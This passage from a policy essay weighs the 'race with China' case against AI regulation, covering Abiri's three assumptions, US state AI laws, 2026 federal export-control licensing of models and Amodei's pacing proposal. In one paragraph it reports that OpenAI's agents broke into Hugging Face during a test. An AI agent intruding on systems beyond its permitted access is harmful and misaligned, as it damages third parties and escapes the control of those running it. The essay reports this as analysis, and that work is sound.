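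| Sheehy | Senate, May 2025 | The nuclear and space races | Government support without interference |
| Nunn | House, June 2025 | The Manhattan Project | American leadership in AI |

Cruz and Thierer, who argued hardest for light regulation, both modelled their policy on the early internet. This was a better choice than Sputnik, because Congress did choose to regulate a new industry lightly in the 1990s, and the industry flourished. Both men cited a ten-year moratorium on internet taxes as the model for AI legislation, Thierer in remarks that the R Street Institute's *Testimony in Review* summarises. The 1998 law set a three-year moratorium, which Congress later extended several times. It was also much narrower than the House's 2025 AI moratorium. States could not put new taxes on internet access, but they could still enforce their laws on fraud, privacy and consumer protection online. The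 House moratorium would have blocked laws written specifically to regulate AI, whatever harm they addressed.

Altman conceded at the hearing that the internet age had not done a good job of protecting children. Anyone who uses the internet as an analogy for AI has to include that in their account of how the internet turned out.

### Whether a lead would last

Abiri teaches law at Peking University's School of Transnational Law. He calls the race argument the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it depends on three assumptions:

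1. A burst of speed from deregulation would give a country a lasting lead.
2. Safety rules slow companies enough to matter in the race.
3. Reaching the frontier first adds more to national security than lightly regulated AI takes away.

All three have to be true. If rules cause almost no delay, for instance, removing them gains almost nothing, however valuable a lead would be.

Abiri cites Stanford University's AI Index against the first assumption. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the lead fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year. He attributes this to falling costs, published research, and researchers who change jobs.

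Those numbers make the lead look more fragile than it was. When two models both answer nearly every question on a test correctly, their scores can differ only slightly, even if one company reached that level many months earlier. But Chinese models have stayed months behind since R1.

Defenders of the race argument can reply that even a short lead would be enough if AI improved in the sudden leap Aschenbrenner expects. Abiri accepts that the sacrifice might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits. But safety rules would also be needed most during such a leap.

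The kind of rule also matters. If American companies are four months ahead and a new law delays each release by one month for testing, their public lead falls to three months and stays there, since the delay doesn't accumulate. A law that slowed American research by a tenth would shrink the lead by over a month each year and eliminate it in a little more than three years, if Chinese companies kept their pace. Chinese companies might slow down too, because they learn partly by copying American models. Still, opponents of regulation have much better reason to fear a law that slows research than one that requires testing.

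### Whether rules slow companies down

Abiri's evidence on the second assumption is mixed. He cites the "regulatory sandbox" in which Britain's financial regulator lets companies try new products under supervision. Companies in the sandbox got authorisation 40 percent faster than usual, and those that completed their tests attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. But the regulator chose which companies to admit, and good companies attract investors anyway. A study he also cites found a much smaller effect, a 15 percent rise in funding.

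A sandbox is also an odd example of regulation that helps business, because it works by making the ordinary rules easier to satisfy. At his May hearing, Cruz promised a bill to create an AI sandbox, which he presented as a way to remove barriers. Both men favor sandboxes but disagree about whether there should be strict rules outside them.

American drug regulation is a better example. The median time for the government to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months before 1992 to about 9.9 months after Congress introduced company fees and a series of reforms. This shows that a government can make safety reviews much quicker if it funds them and sets deadlines. But reviews still take time, and ten months would be longer than the whole American lead in AI. Abiri also cites a finding that 57 percent of institutional investors see clear regulation as the main spur to growth. He presents it as early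 evidence about AI, but it comes from a survey about digital assets such as cryptocurrencies.

His example of Baidu's six-month wait proves Sacks wrong about China, but it also proves that a mandatory assessment can hold a company back for that long. Most later Chinese models got through in weeks, once companies knew what documents to provide. The burden of such a rule seems to depend on how well officials run it, and is probably greatest at the beginning.

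Companies complained most strongly about conflicting rules rather than strict ones. Michael Intrator, head of the data-centre company CoreWeave, told Cruz's committee that states might define the same terms differently, forcing companies to design different products for different states. He said this would hurt newer companies most. Thierer (2025), in *Adam Thierer Testimony*, told a House hearing on 21 May that American AI innovators were "getting squeezed".

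Small companies do find rules harder to afford. Abiri himself cites the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, which raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and led many small banks to stop offering some loans. But most of the 1,000 proposals that Thierer counted were bills that had not passed, and legislatures reject most bills. A patchwork of state laws is also a reason for Congress to write one national law, but the moratorium would have removed the state laws without replacing them.

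Cruz cited Europe as proof that regulation is ruinous. He said the American and European economies were about the same size in 1993, but that by 2025 the American one was more than 50 percent larger, thanks to technology and shale gas, and he blamed Europe's rules. Abiri cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who agrees that such rules have costs but attributes most of the technology gap to Europe's fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets. Her explanation is more convincing than Cruz's for the years before Europe had many digital rules, when American companies already dominated the internet.

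### Whether the country would be safer

The argument for the third assumption is that a country with the best technology can deter its enemies. Vance made a similar argument in Paris. Abiri answers that careless development creates dangers faster than a technological lead removes them. He expects more cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, easier access to biological weapons later, and eventually AI systems that nobody can control. He thinks rules could reduce each danger, for example by requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders, or by requiring tests of a model before its release.

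Events in 2026 supported part of this. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test that OpenAI ran carelessly, though no Chinese advance had forced it to. The episode shows that American AI can threaten American companies whether or not the United States is ahead.

American rules can do little about dangers from abroad, however. If a Chinese company releases an open-weight model that finds flaws in browsers, California cannot recall it by law. The United States would be safer if its own models had found the same flaws earlier and developers had fixed them. Abiri gives too little weight to this benefit of being ahead. But it is a reason to have the best models and to let defenders use them first, and a rule requiring testing before public release would usually help with that.

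Abiri also describes his opponents as more extreme than they are. He defines them as believing that each extra month of speed is worth more than any reduction in risk, which hardly anybody has said. Altman wanted some guardrails, and Thierer's own list asked Congress to give agencies enough money and training to deal with AI and cybersecurity. The more common position in 2025 was that rules could wait. Abiri's tests apply to that position too, but they refute it less decisively, because someone can want to wait for better evidence without believing that rules are worthless.

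### The states went ahead

State legislatures passed AI laws despite calls to wait. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the trade publication The Paypers, it covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report critical incidents, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois followed in July 2026 with the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

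These laws address some of the industry's complaints better than others. They exempt small companies. Although the laws differ, a company that reports every incident within 72 hours will also meet California's deadline, so it need not build a different product for each state. Publishing a framework takes little time from research, and an annual audit takes more, though nobody will know how much until 2028.

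The Trump administration kept trying to stop states from regulating AI. In November 2025, the legal commentary site CAFE noted that a draft order against state AI laws had emerged within days of the Genesis Mission. Together, CAFE observed, the two would give selected companies federal resources while taking away states' power to hold them accountable. Trump signed an order in December directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

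At a House hearing on 14 January, Democrats attacked Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, over this campaign, according to the introduction to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2026). Scientific American reported that they also pressed him about cuts to the science agencies. The cuts were still an issue nine months after Stevens complained that the government talked about a race while cutting research.

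### Federal controls on American models

In June 2026 the federal government took control of which AI models companies could release. Lawfare, a national security law publication, described the events in October in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. An executive order created a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly said it did not require a licence. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and it did not let them return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model because the government asked it to.

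In 2025 Fist and Allen defended export controls as a way to hold China back. A year later the government used them to take an American company's products off the market for nearly three weeks. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act had done that to any company. The episode is hard to reconcile with the claim that the United States cannot afford to delay its own companies. Defenders of the administration could say that it acted against a particular danger without constantly burdening every company, as a general law would. That argument would be more persuasive if outsiders could see how officials decide, but in early November, according to The Information, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

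### Amodei, Sacks and the pace of development

By then some of the industry's leaders were asking for stricter rules. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" AI systems that develop other AI systems. In September Amodei called for a slowdown, with support from Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk.

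In November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes a law requiring the leading AI companies to assess risks, accept outside testing and have evaluators on their premises. The government could block a risky training run, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", in which a regulated industry gets the government to write rules in its favour, according to Axios. The suspicion is reasonable, since large companies can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than a new competitor can. Anthropic had also given its critics some evidence with a confidential bill that it circulated in Congress and that *Politico* published in October. The bill would have overridden some state laws, and safety advocates thought it weaker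 than the main bill already under discussion. Anthropic promised to rewrite the wording on state laws.

But Sacks's charge fits the November plan less well. Most of the plan wouldn't apply to a small company that doesn't build frontier models, while the government could stop Anthropic's training runs. Support from Anthropic's rivals doesn't disprove the charge, because established companies might all gain from keeping newcomers out. But a company can profit from a rule that is also necessary, so the charge is more about Amodei's motives than about whether the danger is real.

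A better objection is that a wait of 60 to 90 days could use up most of the three-month lead that American companies have over the best Chinese open-weight model, not counting unreleased models. Amodei has argued since January 2025 for tighter chip controls, which might lengthen the lead enough for American companies to wait without losing it. His plan therefore depends on holding China back, so the Chinese government would see it as a plan for American dominance as well as for safety.

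### Which Manhattan Project

The 2024 commission wanted public money and priority for AI companies, and its recommendation did not mention controlling what they released. The government has since gained a good deal of control while spending little compared with the companies. Alondra Nelson, who ran the White House science office under Biden, noticed early that the government's actions didn't match its words. In remarks that CAFE quotes, she said that Trump's AI policy "performs itself as being laissez-faire and deregulatory", but that no government since perhaps the early twentieth century had been so involved in one industry.

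The events of 2026 resemble the wartime Manhattan Project in their secrecy and in that a few officials made the decisions without a new law from Congress. They differ in ownership, since there were no atomic bomb companies for the government to regulate in 1942.

American nuclear policy after the war is a closer parallel. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government a monopoly on fissionable material and put a civilian commission in charge of it. A second act, in 1954, let private companies own and run reactors if the commission gave them a licence. The arrangement that Lawfare describes is similar to the 1954 system because private companies own the technology but need the government's consent to use it. But Congress debated the nuclear licensing system and wrote it into law, whereas AI companies in 2026 had to work with an order whose text denied that it created a licensing system.

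The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* resemble the Chicago physicists who wrote the Franck Report, except that the employees could appeal publicly.
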